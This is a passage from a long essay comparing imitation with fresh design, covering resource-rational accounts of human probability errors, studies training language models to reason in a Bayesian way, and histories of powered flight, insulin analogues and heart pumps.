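Most real problems are much larger. To reason exactly about n yes-or-no facts that may all bear on one another, a mind needs a probability for each of their 2ⁿ combinations. Thirty facts have about a billion combinations, and a hundred have about 10³⁰. Problems in which most facts are unrelated need far fewer probabilities, but not all problems are like that. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) note in *Resource-rational analysis* that computing exact solutions to the problems people face is often intractable. However fast its hardware, an emulation would often never reach an exact answer, so it would have to use approximations, which introduce errors.

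This suggests another reading of human mistakes, in which they are the price of a good approximation. Lieder and Griffiths turn the idea into a method. A researcher lists the mental operations that a brain can perform and what each one costs in time and effort, then works out which heuristic h would be best:

h* = the h that maximises E[value of the result] − E[cost of running h]

The researcher then checks whether people behave as h* predicts. If they do, the mistake is resource-rational, meaning that avoiding it would take more mental effort than it is worth.

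Anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to the first number that comes to mind, is a good example. Lieder and Griffiths describe a model in which people start from an initial guess and keep proposing small random adjustments, accepting or rejecting each one. With enough adjustments, the process arrives at the Bayesian answer. Suppose the right answer is 100, the initial guess is 40, and each round of adjustment closes a fifth of the remaining gap on average. After five rounds the estimate is about 80, and after twenty it is about 99. Someone who stops after five rounds is clearly biased towards 40, but if little depends on the answer, fifteen more rounds would be a waste of time.

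Choices show a similar pattern. If one button pays out 70% of the time and another 30%, the best policy is always to press the first. People usually press it only about 70% of the time, as they would if they imagined a single outcome before each press and acted on it. They then win 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time instead of 70%. Imagining three outcomes and going with the majority takes three times as long and raises the figure only to 61%. According to an analysis by Vul and colleagues that Lieder and Griffiths cite, imagining just one outcome is best whenever acting takes at most three times as long as imagining an outcome. People also move towards always choosing the better option when more money is at stake, as the theory predicts.

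The theory is less convincing for the screening problem. Lieder and Griffiths cite work by the economist Xavier Gabaix, who showed that a mind with limited attention should ignore variables that seldom matter much, and that such a mind would neglect base rates. That policy may be sensible for a busy person, but it is harder to see why it would be sensible when all three numbers are given, the arithmetic takes a minute, and the answer affects whether a patient has a biopsy. A defender would have to reply that people are applying a habit that serves them well elsewhere.

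Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. In one set of planning experiments, people did about 86% as well as the optimal strategy, judged on both the quality of their decisions and the time they spent, but they chose the same steps as that strategy only 55% of the time. If people don't behave as the model predicts, researchers may also revise their assumptions about how much time and effort thinking takes and try again, so a good fit after several revisions is weak evidence that people are using their resources well.

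### Which errors an engineer could fix

More computation should reduce both anchoring and the button-pressing error, and an emulation could have plenty of it, but faster hardware alone would not help. The rule for when to stop thinking is part of the brain, so an emulation running at ten times normal speed would stop after the same five rounds and give the same biased answer in a tenth of the time. The engineer would have to change the stopping rule or persuade the emulated person to think for longer.

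People make fewer errors like the one in the screening problem when the numbers are presented in a better format. A hospital can print the numbers differently, and a doctor can use a calculator. Both fixes are inexpensive, and neither requires access to the brain.

Neither more computation nor natural frequencies would correct every error. If a mind starts with the wrong assumptions, more computation brings it closer to the wrong answer. For example, someone who ignores the base rate and treats cancer and health as equally likely before the test will settle on 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.096), or about 89%, and further thought will only make them surer of it. Natural frequencies would help if somebody had already counted the cases, but in most situations nobody has.

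The neuroscientist Jeffrey Beck and colleagues suspect that much human error comes from the brain's reliance on simplifications with biases built in. Lieder and Griffiths recount the group's argument that the random noise measured in neurons is too small to explain how variable and inaccurate people's performance is. An engineer could correct those biases only by identifying what the brain leaves out and adding it back without making the calculation too slow to use. An emulation does not by itself supply that understanding.

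### Teaching language models to update their beliefs

Engineers can read and change every parameter of a language model, and they have already tried to correct how these models reason about probability. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models act as a flight-booking assistant. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights to a simulated customer and was then told which one the customer preferred. The flights differed in price, duration, departure time and number of stops, and the model had to infer from the customer's choices which of these the customer cared about. Because there were only 624 possible customers, Qiu and colleagues could program an ideal reasoner that applied Bayes' rule exactly.

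After the fifth round, the ideal reasoner picked the right flight 81% of the time. Google's small Gemma 2 model was right 37% of the time, barely better than chance and no better than after the first round. Human volunteers, who saw a smaller set of customers, improved from 39% to 47%.

Qiu and colleagues then trained Gemma in two ways. One version learned from an assistant that always knew the right flight, and it reached 61%. The other learned to imitate the ideal reasoner, including its wrong guesses, and it reached 76%. The ideal reasoner's guesses were better lessons, even when wrong, because they depend only on what the assistant has seen so far. A model that imitates them has to learn how evidence should shift a guess. The right answer can't teach this in the first round, when nobody can know what the customer likes.

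The skill carried over to other tasks. With no further training, the imitator recommended hotels with 66% accuracy, against 37% for the original model, and chose products in an online shop with 73% accuracy, against 54%. When real people played the customer, the trained models did better than the ideal reasoner. People's choices don't always match their stated preferences, and the ideal reasoner did not allow for that.

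A model could give Bayesian answers without computing them in a Bayesian way. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) checked for this in the same Gemma models. The imitator agreed with the ideal reasoner's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model that had learned from right answers. A simple statistical readout could recover an estimate of the customer's preferences from the imitator's middle layers. Transplanting this estimate into the other model made its recommendations more Bayesian, but still less so than the imitator's. So the training had improved both the estimate and how the model used it.

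These models were small and already old. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested stronger ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model received a table of past cases and had to estimate the probability of an outcome in a new case. In a separate question, it had to choose an action, given the penalty for each kind of mistake. With extended reasoning on, the best models made no errors when the cases had one feature or none. Errors appeared at three features and grew at five, mostly because the estimated probabilities were inaccurate. Some of this inaccuracy arose because models assumed a different relation between features and outcome than the one Sun and colleagues had used, which more computation does not correct.

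Sun and colleagues also distinguished bad estimates from bad choices. Suppose a doctor should treat a patient if the chance of illness is above 20%. If the true chance is 30%, a model that estimates 10% and so withholds treatment has made a bad estimate, while one that correctly estimates 30% and still withholds treatment has made a bad choice. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 made the second mistake in more than a tenth of cases even when the question stated the probability. Training models to estimate better did not reliably improve their choices, and training them to choose better did not improve their estimates. If human brains are similar, correcting an emulated person's sense of probability might hardly change their decisions.

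### Knowing when not to guess

A mind should also know how far to trust its own answers. A forecaster is calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Someone who feels 90% sure of 100 answers but gets only 70 right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Calibrated estimates can still be useless, though. If 1% of the women at a screening have breast cancer, a doctor who skipped the mammograms and told each woman she had a 1% chance of having it would be perfectly calibrated but would not help identify which women have it.

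Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) measures something related. The firm asks models difficult factual questions and allows them to decline. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that were not correct, so a model that always admits ignorance scores 0% and one that always guesses scores close to 100%. The leading models differ enormously:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Reported |
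|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October 2026 |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | October 2026 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | October 2026 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | November 2026 |

A model with a high rate can still answer more questions correctly than a model with a low one. The test also gives a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. Together with the rates above, these scores imply that Carbon gets about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong, while Opus gets about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus is much more likely to guess when it doesn't have the answer.

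The rate is not a pure measure of calibration either, because a model might estimate its chances perfectly and still guess. Whether it should guess depends on the scoring. If p is the chance of being right, and a right answer gains one point while a wrong one loses one, a guess adds p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so guessing helps only when p is above one half. A developer who trains a model with no penalty for wrong answers is teaching it to guess, because a guess then raises the expected score whenever p is above zero.

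Developers can change this habit quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, while its accuracy rose slightly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero.

### Did any of this come from studying the brain?

Almost none of this work relied on copying human reasoning. Qiu and colleagues took their standard from probability theory and say they were not trying to reproduce human behaviour. Their volunteers scored 47% on a task where the ideal reasoner scored 81%, so a faithful copy of human reasoning would have been a worse example to learn from than the ideal reasoner. Sun and colleagues did borrow from psychology, but only a way of designing experiments.

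Ideas have also travelled in the other direction, with psychologists trying to understand the brain using tools that engineers had invented for machines. Lieder and Griffiths took the core of their theory from AI researchers, who had asked in the 1980s and 1990s what the best program would be for a computer with limited time and memory. The model of anchoring by small adjustments also drew on methods from computer science and statistics.

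This case mostly supports the replacement argument, although the language models that Qiu and colleagues corrected are neural networks, which were loosely inspired by the brain. The correction itself was not. The improvement argument is right that a mind can learn to reason better about probability with little effort. But the nearest equivalent for an emulated person would be to practise thousands of problems with an ideal reasoner as tutor, and a living person can already do that. Qiu and colleagues leave open how much people would learn from it.

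## Powered flight

Supporters of the replacement argument cite the aeroplane more than any other example. Inventors tried for centuries to copy birds, but the machines that finally worked had fixed wings and propellers. Their inventors still learned a good deal from birds, and the strength of the example depends on how much of that knowledge they needed.

### Separating lift from thrust

A bird's wing holds the bird up and, by flapping, drives it forward. Most early designs for flying machines copied this. The University of Houston's *The Airplane as a Bird* says that copying birds kept people on the ground, because a wing that produces both forces has to move in a far more complex way than it appears to.

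According to History of Information, the English landowner George Cayley separated lift from propulsion in 1799, when he designed a machine with a fixed wing to support it and paddles to push it along. Ten years later, in *On Aerial Navigation*, he explained the principle by describing how large birds skim through the air without moving their wings. The air pushes at right angles to the slightly tilted wing. Most of that push acts upwards and carries the bird's weight, while a small part acts backwards and slows the bird down. Any steady force that cancels the backward part will therefore keep a fixed wing in the air.

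Cayley also took his numbers from birds. A rook weighs about one pound for each square foot of wing and flies at about 34.5 feet a second, so he imagined a machine with 200 square feet of wing that would carry 200 pounds at 35 feet a second. With the wing tilted 6 degrees, the backward force is 200 × tan 6°, or about 21 pounds. Overcoming it takes 21 × 35 = 735 foot-pounds a second, or about 1.3 horsepower, not counting the air resistance of the pilot and the frame.

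Cayley hoped for a steam engine weighing about 163 pounds per horsepower, including an hour's fuel and water. At that rate, the engine alone would have weighed more than the 200 pounds the wing could carry. He had a sound principle almost a century before anyone flew a powered aeroplane.

### Lilienthal's curved wings

The German engineer Otto Lilienthal followed birds more closely. He and his brother Gustav grew up watching storks, and in the 1870s he built an apparatus to measure the forces on wings like a stork's. Massinari (2025) rebuilt the apparatus and describes how it worked in *Experimental and Computational Aerodynamics of Lilienthal's Rundlaufapparat*. Falling weights turned a shaft with two arms, each carrying a test wing around a circle seven metres across. Lilienthal worked out the drag from the weight needed to keep the wings moving, and measured the lift with a counterbalanced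 lever.

Lilienthal (1911), in *Bird flight as a basis of aviation*, first published in German in 1889, found that a curved wing lifted more than a flat one at the same speed and angle. He considered the direction of the force even more important. On a flat wing, the air presses at right angles to the surface, so tilting the wing to gain lift always adds drag. On a curved wing, the force leans further forward, which gives more lift for less drag.

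The American bicycle maker Wilbur Wright confirmed this in *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901). If the air had pressed at right angles to the wings of his 108-pound glider, it would have caused 24 pounds of drag at an angle of 13 degrees. He measured only 23 pounds, including the resistance of the frame and wires.

Lilienthal then built gliders and flew them thousands of times between 1891 and 1896, up to about 250 metres at a time. He sold at least nine copies of one model, which the German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2016) calls the first aircraft in series production. DLR engineers have built and tested a replica.

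Lilienthal also copied features of birds that later designers dropped. He believed that an efficient machine needed wings with the shape and properties of a large bird's. The inner part of each wing would stay still and provide support, while the tips would flap to provide thrust. He tested an engine that flapped the tips. He balanced by swinging his body from side to side. He crashed in August 1896 and died the next day.

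### How the Wrights learned to balance

News of Lilienthal's death revived Wilbur Wright's old interest in flight, and his brother Orville soon shared it. They divided the problem into wings, engines and balance, and decided that balance was the part nobody had solved. A machine weighing 8,000 pounds had already lifted itself off the ground, but its makers could not balance or steer it.

Lilienthal's method would not have worked on a large machine. As Wright and Wright explain in *The Early History of the Airplane*, a gust pushes harder on a bigger wing, but the pilot's body weighs the same. The brothers wanted the pilot to level the machine by setting the left and right wings at different angles. The wind would then supply the leveling force, which would increase with the size of the wings.

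In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter of May 1900, Wright told Chanute, an engineer who also built gliders, that buzzards level themselves by twisting their wing tips in opposite directions. His own machine would twist its wings in the same way, a method that became known as wing-warping. In *Observations on Soaring* (1900), Wright noted that buzzards, which hold their wings in a V, have more trouble in strong winds than hawks, which hold theirs level. Many inventors relied on V-shaped wings for balance, but the Wrights rejected them.

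It is less clear that birds gave the brothers the idea of warping. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Experiments of 1899* traces the mechanism to a paper box that Wilbur twisted in the bicycle shop in July 1899. Orville had already suggested turning the wings with gears, but these would have been too heavy. Wilbur saw that two wings, one above the other, could twist like the box and still be stiff, and he tested a kite built this way within days. He wrote his letter about buzzards some ten months later.

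Callander (1989), in *The Critical Twist*, reports that Orville later said he could think of nothing original that the brothers had learned from birds. He compared it to learning magic from a magician, since people notice how the trick works only after they know what to look for. Orville had a stake in this claim, because the brothers had spent years in court defending wing warping as their own invention. But if he was right, a map of the brain would be most useful to people who already had a good theory of what they were looking at, which is bad news for anyone who hopes to get the design of a better mind from the map itself.

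The method of control soon became even less like a bird's. When the pilot twisted the wings in free flight, the wing at the steeper angle met more resistance and slowed, so the machine turned the wrong way. The brothers fixed this with a movable vertical rudder, which no bird has. Other designers then replaced wing twisting with ailerons, small hinged surfaces that have the same effect. The French experimenter Robert Esnault-Pelterie had introduced them because he thought twisting would weaken the wings.

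### An error in the lift equation

The Wrights designed their first gliders with published figures and an equation that NASA gives as

L = k × V² × A × c

Here L is the lift in pounds, V the wind speed in miles per hour and A the wing area in square feet. The Smeaton coefficient, k, is the force of a one-mile-an-hour wind on a one-square-foot flat plate facing it directly. The lift coefficient, c, is the lift of a given wing at a given angle, divided by the force on a flat plate of the same area facing the wind.

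For the glider of 1901, the brothers used the accepted value of k, 0.005, and Lilienthal's value of c for a wing at 3 degrees, 0.545. With 308 square feet of wing in a wind of 17 miles per hour, the equation gives

L = 0.005 × 17² × 308 × 0.545 ≈ 243 pounds

The calculated lift was just enough to carry the glider and its pilot, who together weighed 240 pounds. But at the angle used in the calculation, the glider could not lift its own 100 pounds, and Wilbur Wright estimated that the actual lift was barely a third of the calculated amount.

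The brothers later settled on 0.0033 for k, very close to the modern value of 0.00326. With that figure the equation gives 160 pounds, so the accepted coefficient had overstated the lift by about half. It was not the only error. Wright also estimated that their instrument showed wind speeds nearly 15% too high, and that Lilienthal's 0.545 was nearly 50% too high for their wing. Making the corrections one after another accounts for the missing lift:

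| Correction | Calculated lift |
|---|---|
| None | 243 pounds |
| Smeaton coefficient of 0.0033 | 160 pounds |
| Wind of 14.8 miles per hour instead of 17 | 121 pounds |
| Lift coefficient of 0.36 instead of 0.545 | 81 pounds |

The last figure is exactly a third of the first, but this is partly luck, because the estimates were rough and the calculation leaves out the lift that a machine loses by having one wing above another.

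The harm done by the wrong coefficient also depends on how Lilienthal calculated his tables, which historians still debate. Massinari explains that Lilienthal may have divided his measurements by a high value of k or compared them directly with the measured force on a flat plate. In the first case, his lift coefficients would have been too low, and multiplying them by a similarly high k would have cancelled most of the error.

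The Wrights stopped relying on other people's figures and, in the autumn of 1901, built a wind tunnel. Its balance compared the lift of a model wing directly with the force on a flat plate, so they did not need to know k or the exact wind speed. They measured nearly 50 shapes, each at 19 angles between 0 and 45 degrees. According to NASA, they found that Lilienthal's figures were right for his own short, rounded wings but did not apply to their long, rectangular ones.

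The Wright brothers designed their 1902 glider from their own tables and made nearly 1,000 flights in it. They also used the tables to design propellers, which they treated as wings moving along a spiral path. The first pair turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than earlier experimenters had achieved. On 17 December 1903 their powered machine flew four times, the last time for 59 seconds.

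Birds had therefore contributed the principle that a fixed, curved wing can carry a weight, and possibly the principle that a flyer can balance by twisting its wings. The Wrights needed both principles, but they did not need to copy a bird, and they got the numbers that made the machine work by testing wings. Their need for these principles is weak evidence against the third premise of the replacement argument, that engineers need little knowledge of how the biological design works. It is weak because the wind-tunnel tests would probably have shown the value of a curved wing even if nobody had ever measured a stork's.

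### Are aeroplanes better than birds?

Aeroplanes fly much faster than birds and carry far more. An airliner carries hundreds of people at about 900 kilometres an hour. The heaviest flying birds weigh around 20 kilograms, and few birds exceed 100 kilometres an hour in level flight.

Whether birds use less energy than aeroplanes depends on whether energy is measured per journey or per kilogram. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo cites figures from AI Impacts and says that aeroplanes come nowhere near the energy efficiency of birds. That is plainly true per journey, because a bird is so much lighter. Per kilogram, the two can be close. A bar-tailed godwit uses up roughly half its weight flying about 11,000 kilometres from Alaska to New Zealand, and a long-range airliner burns perhaps 40% of its take-off weight on a similar or longer flight. Fat and jet fuel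 hold similar amounts of energy per kilogram. An albatross does better than either, because it takes much of its energy from the wind.

Birds are still much better than aircraft at fine control. They adjust constantly to small changes in the air, take off from rough ground and land on branches. They also heal and grow new feathers.

Aeroplanes are therefore better than birds at carrying people and cargo, which is what people wanted them for. But more than a century of engineering has not produced a machine that is better than a bird at everything birds do. If a "better mind" means one that does certain valuable work better than people do, flight is an encouraging example for designers who want to start from scratch. It is much less encouraging if the new mind has to match a human in every respect.

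### What people infer about AI

Kokotajlo uses flight to argue that the brain's complexity and efficiency are almost no evidence that AI is hard to build. He is responding to a common argument that advanced AI is far away because the brain has some property, such as its ability to learn from little data, that evolution took a very long time to produce and that nobody knows how to build. Kokotajlo replies that the brain would have such properties even if AI were easy to build. Evolution had to fit the brain through the birth canal and run it on little energy, so it found intricate ways to get more out of fewer neurons. An engineer who can build a network ten times as large might not need any of them.

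To repair the argument, someone would have to show that AI needs the property and that researchers are unlikely to work out how to build it soon. In 1895, a sceptic could have said that flying machines needed a bird's energy efficiency and skill at balancing. The efficiency turned out to be unnecessary, and the Wrights solved balance within a few years.

Kokotajlo also argues that engines determined when people learned to fly. The power-to-weight ratio of engines caught up with that of bird muscle at about the time of the first flights, according to data an assistant collected. He thinks insight determined who flew first, but not the decade in which it happened.

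The Wrights' own figures support his view. They planned a 600-pound machine with an eight-horsepower engine. Introducing Wilbur's lecture in 1901, Chanute said that the lightest steam engines of fifteen years earlier had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. At that rate, the engine would have taken up 480 of the 600 pounds. By 1901, petrol engines weighed 12.5 to 15 pounds per horsepower, so an eight-horsepower engine would have weighed only 100 to 120 pounds. But the 8,000-pound machine that nobody could steer had lifted itself about eight years before the lecture. Power alone was therefore not enough, though people soon learned to control a powered machine.

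Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence about AI and would like to know whether it is typical of attempts to build something that nature already has.

Other writers distrust the comparison altogether. They argue that an aeroplane would fly just as well if birds had never existed, because its flight does not depend on resembling one. The builders of flapping machines relied only on that resemblance, so they could not predict whether their machines would lift off. Cayley could explain, without mentioning birds, why his wing would hold a weight. On this view, expecting a computer to think because it has as many connections as a brain repeats the mistake of the builders of flapping machines.

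This objection applies equally to the replacement argument. The fact that aeroplane designers gave up flapping is not, by itself, a reason to expect AI designers to give up the brain's methods. But analogies can still suggest what to test. Lilienthal guessed from birds that curved wings would lift better, and his apparatus showed that he was right. Calculation without testing also failed. The Wrights' calculations for their 1901 glider did not depend on any resemblance to birds and were still wrong by a factor of three.

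In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compares deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, to the light engine that made aeroplanes possible. He compares human-level intelligence to the Moon, which no aeroplane can reach however much engineers improve it. In his analogy, getting there will take something like a rocket, built on different principles, and nobody yet knows how strong the gravity is.

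If Brooks is right that achieving human-level intelligence is like reaching the Moon, copying the brain looks more attractive, because only the brain is known to have got there. However, he gives no independent reason for comparing it to reaching the Moon instead of, say, crossing the Atlantic, and he admits that he found the analogy to fit a belief he already held. Deep learning has taken AI much further than he expected when he wrote in about 2020, which makes the Moon look like a poor choice.

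Defenders of brain-inspired AI reply more simply that aeroplanes kept the wing. People had already flown in balloons, which used nothing from birds, but balloons were slow and hard to steer. The aeroplane did better by taking the one part of the bird that mattered and leaving out the feathers and the flapping. Artificial neural networks may have done the same with the brain, by keeping a large web of adjustable connections and dropping most of the biology. This account of aviation is fair, and it supports studying the brain for its main principles, but it gives no reason to think that a detailed copy would be worth the trouble.

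### Does thinking resemble flying?

The Wrights could measure progress easily. A wing that produces more lift for the same drag is better, and they could compare two wings using a balance. There is no such measure for a mind as a whole, though there is for some of its skills. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model to update its beliefs, they could compare every answer with an exact standard, which is one reason the correction took so few resources. Flight is probably a good guide to skills that can be measured this way, but a poor guide to others, such as judging which problems are worth working on.

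Flight also has a compact theory. The Wrights' lift equation has only four quantities on its right-hand side, and a designer who knows them can calculate the size of a wing. The Wrights did not have the modern theory of lift, which Massinari dates to 1902–1906, but the equation and their own tables were enough. Engineers also never had to fully understand birds. According to a history of flapping machines that Kokotajlo quotes, nobody yet has a comprehensive theory of flapping flight. In Salamon and colleagues' terms, flight with fixed wings is highly intelligible. AI designers may be able to ignore most of the brain as safely as the Wrights ignored feathers if intelligence is highly intelligible too. But if it is a collection of special-case tricks, they may never find an equivalent of the lift equation.

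Cayley's solution also required that separate parts could provide lift and thrust. Nobody knows how far the functions of thought can be separated in this way. In Bouchacourt and Buschman's model of working memory, for example, the same shared network makes memory flexible and limits its capacity, so an engineer could not change one without affecting the other.

AI is easier to develop in small steps than flying machines were. Wright pointed out that a boat which reaches 40 miles an hour with 1,000 horsepower will still move at 4 miles an hour with one, whereas a 1,000-horsepower aeroplane would need at least 500 horsepower to stay up at all. People could therefore improve ships gradually, but flying machines were useless until they were nearly right. AI is more like the ship, because a program that thinks badly can still do some useful work. Its designers can make money from weak systems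 while they improve them, so they have less need of a working example to copy.

The most important difference is that no nineteenth-century inventor had a working copy of a bird, so none had to choose between improving one and building something else. Flapping machines failed because they were crude imitations, and their failure does not show that a good imitation would be useless. A whole brain emulation would be more like an artificial bird that copied every muscle and feather and could fly. Flight shows that engineers can succeed without a faithful copy, but it is weak evidence about how easily they could have improved one. Insulin and the heart are better tests of that, because engineers could study both in working order before they adjusted or replaced them.

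## Insulin and heart pumps

Doctors have treated diabetes with insulin since 1922 and failing hearts with mechanical pumps since the 1960s. Engineers could study both biological designs while they worked. They improved insulin by slightly changing the natural molecule, but they improved heart pumps by making blood flow continuously instead of in pulses, as a natural heart does.

### Swapping two amino acids

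Insulin is a hormone from the pancreas that makes cells take sugar out of the blood. It is a small protein with 51 amino acids in two chains. The biochemist Frederick Sanger finished working out their order in 1955, and Dorothy Hodgkin's group found its three-dimensional structure in 1969. From 1982, patients could inject human insulin made by bacteria that carried a gene for it.

This insulin was an exact copy of the natural hormone, but it worked too slowly. According to *Impact of structure and formulation changes on the function of insulin products*, people had to inject it 30 minutes before eating, which was hard to time. The delay occurs because insulin molecules clump together.

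1. Cells in the pancreas store insulin at high concentration along with zinc. Under these conditions the molecules form clumps of six, known as hexamers.
2. When the cells release the insulin, the blood dilutes it and the zinc drifts away. As *A review of modern insulin analogue pharmacokinetic and pharmacodynamic profiles* explains, the hexamers then separate into pairs and single molecules. Only single molecules can act on cells.
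3. An injection leaves a concentrated drop of insulin under the skin, where dilution takes much longer. The hexamers are too big to enter the blood quickly, so most of the insulin has to wait until they break up.
4. In an edited version, insulin lispro, the amino acids at positions 28 and 29 of the B chain have changed places. Natural insulin has proline followed by lysine, and lispro has lysine followed by proline. This weakens the contact between molecules, so the hexamers break up sooner and the insulin reaches the blood faster.

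*Development of insulin and its pharmacology and perioperative use* reports that ordinary human insulin starts to work after about 30 minutes and lasts 7 to 8 hours, while lispro starts after about 15 minutes and lasts 2 to 5 hours. The shorter duration is useful too, because insulin that is still active long after a meal can push blood sugar dangerously low.

The idea for the swap came from another human hormone, IGF-1. *Evolution of insulin therapy* credits Richard DiMarchi and his group at the drug company Eli Lilly, who noticed that IGF-1 resembles insulin but clumps less tightly. IGF-1 has lysine before proline at the matching place, so they tried the same order in insulin. Lispro went on sale in 1996.

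Lispro easily passes the evolutionary optimality challenge. Lilly's chemists wanted a drug that people could inject just before a meal. Evolution had not selected for this, because our ancestors never injected insulin, and hexamers are a good way for the pancreas to store it. Lispro lowers blood sugar about as much as natural insulin does, and a healthy person whose pancreas made lispro would probably gain nothing.

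The chemists also had to keep some of the clumping, because hexamers make the drug more stable in its vial. Gast, Schüler and colleagues (2017), in *Rapid-Acting and Human Insulins*, found that lispro still forms compact hexamers there if the solution contains zinc and phenol-like compounds. *Unraveling Light-Activated Insulin Action in Regulating Blood Glucose* describes how researchers searched for fast insulins by trying various substitutions where the molecules touch, then keeping those that still bound well to insulin's receptor and made a stable drug. More than one substitution worked. Insulin aspart, for example, has aspartic acid in place of the proline at position 28.

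This is the kind of result that supporters of the improvement argument hope for. Once people had the design, they found a small change that helped without spoiling the rest. However, lispro went on sale 27 years after Hodgkin determined insulin's structure, and insulin is tiny. Each of its 51 positions could hold any of 19 other amino acids, so there are 51 × 19 = 969 possible single substitutions, few enough for a laboratory to test them all. A human brain has roughly 10¹⁵ synapses, so nobody could improve it by testing every single change.

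### Pumps without a pulse

Most early heart pumps imitated the heartbeat. The Jarvik-7, first implanted in a patient in 1982, replaced the whole heart with two chambers. A compressor outside the body inflated a balloon in each chamber in turn, through hoses that pierced the skin. The first recipient, Barney Clark, lived for 112 days and several times asked his doctors to let him die, according to Popular Science's *No Pulse*.

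Most patients who need a long-term pump now receive a left ventricular assist device. It leaves the heart in place and does much of the pumping for the left ventricle, the chamber that sends blood around the body. An early model, the HeartMate XVE, filled and emptied like a ventricle. *Evolutions in Cardiovascular Implants* reports that more patients survived for two years with it than with medication alone, but its moving parts tended to wear out.

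The alternative was a rotor that pushes blood in a steady stream. In the 1980s, Richard Wampler designed a temporary pump modelled on the Archimedes screw, an ancient device for raising water. Many doctors expected its fast rotor to destroy red blood cells. *Durable Mechanical Circulatory Support versus Organ Transplantation* says that it damaged very few of them, even at 25,000 turns a minute. Robert Jarvik then developed bearings that could run in blood for long periods, which made permanent rotary pumps possible.

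Slaughter, Rogers and colleagues (2009), in *Advanced heart failure treated with continuous-flow left ventricular assist device*, compared the two approaches in 200 patients who were unsuitable for a transplant. They randomly assigned 134 patients to a rotary pump, the HeartMate II, and 66 to the beating HeartMate XVE. They counted a treatment as a success if the patient was alive two years later and had not had a disabling stroke or another operation to repair or replace the pump.

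| Result after two years | Continuous flow | Pulsatile flow |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment succeeded | 46% (62 of 134) | 11% (7 of 66) |
| Estimated survival | 58% | 24% |

The American College of Cardiology's *Advanced Heart Failure Treated With Continuous-Flow Left Ventricular Assist Device* (2013) attributes most of the difference in success rates to patients with rotary pumps needing fewer operations. Cardiovascular Business' *Heart Failure Treatments Widen with Continuous-Flow Assist Devices* reports that surgeons had to repair or replace 10% of the rotary pumps and 36% of the beating ones. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the rotary pump was a better machine. It is much weaker evidence about whether the body needs a pulse, because the two pumps differed in durability and size as well as in how they moved blood.

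Billy Cohn, a surgeon at the Texas Heart Institute, thought the pulse hardly mattered. He told KPBS (2011) that the heart needs a pulse because its tissue gets its blood between beats, but that once the heart is gone "none of the other organs seem to care much". He and his colleague Bud Frazier had replaced a calf's heart with two rotary pumps, and then did the same for a man, Craig Lewis. Lewis lived for more than a month without a pulse before he died of the disease that had destroyed his heart. Cohn compared companies that were still building artificial hearts that beat to the inventors of flapping aircraft.

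By then, doctors knew that patients with rotary pumps often bled, especially from the gut. One cause is damage to von Willebrand factor, a protein that helps platelets stick to an injured vessel. The protein forms very long chains, and the longest are the best at stopping bleeding. Blood passing through a rotor undergoes strong shear, meaning that neighbouring layers of fluid move at very different speeds. Shear pulls the chains open and exposes points where an enzyme can cut them. The patients also take drugs to keep clots from blocking the pump, so they have little protection left when a vessel breaks.

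In *Pulsatility as a Potential Regulator of Cardiovascular Biology*, Lutomski, Pisano and colleagues (2026) distinguish the harm done by the rotor from the harm done by the missing pulse, though people sometimes blame all of it on the pulse. The rotor's shear damages the clotting factor. The loss of the pulse affects the cells that line the arteries, which respond to regular stretching by producing nitric oxide, which relaxes the vessels and discourages clots and inflammation. A weak pulse may also promote the growth of fragile, malformed vessels in the gut, which would add to the bleeding. The evidence about the pulse is weaker, since everyone who receives a pump already has severe heart failure, and Lutomski and colleagues accept that part of their proposed mechanism has had little direct testing in patients.

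The next major pump, the HeartMate 3, addressed both problems. Magnets hold its rotor in place without bearings, which leaves wider gaps for the blood and reduces shear. The rotor also changes speed every two seconds to produce a small artificial pulse. Mehra and colleagues reported a trial of 1,028 patients in 2019. After two years, 77% of those with a HeartMate 3 were alive and had not had a disabling stroke or an operation to replace or remove the pump, compared with 65% of those with a HeartMate II. The HeartMate 3 patients also bled less often.

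Patients still bled, though. In *Early Postoperative Changes in Von Willebrand Factor Activity*, 24 of 74 people with a HeartMate 3 bled from the gut more than two months after the operation. Researchers examined the clotting factor's chains in 31 patients whose earlier tests had been abnormal, and all 31 had lost many of the longest ones.

The rotary pump supports the replacement argument's claim that engineers do better with their own design than with a refined imitation. It is not better than a real heart, though, and a transplant is still the preferred treatment for patients who can have one. The pump also counts against the idea that designers need to know little about the original. Engineers could build a good pump by aiming for enough blood per minute and a long working life. But they had not specified that it should leave a clotting protein intact or keep stretching the arteries,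 because a healthy heart does both without anyone noticing. Someone designing a mind to do well on a list of tasks could make a similar omission, since nobody has a complete list of what a human mind does.

### How often engineers copy nature

The zoologist Steven Vogel compared the two kinds of design at length in his book *Cats' Paws and Catapults* (1998). *Rhino horns and paper cups* (Vogel 2000) summarises his conclusion that deliberate copying has mattered less to technology than people think. He found decent evidence of it for a few inventions, including barbed wire, earphones, rayon and streamlined bodies. In a later lecture, he said that close imitation "has had no glorious history".

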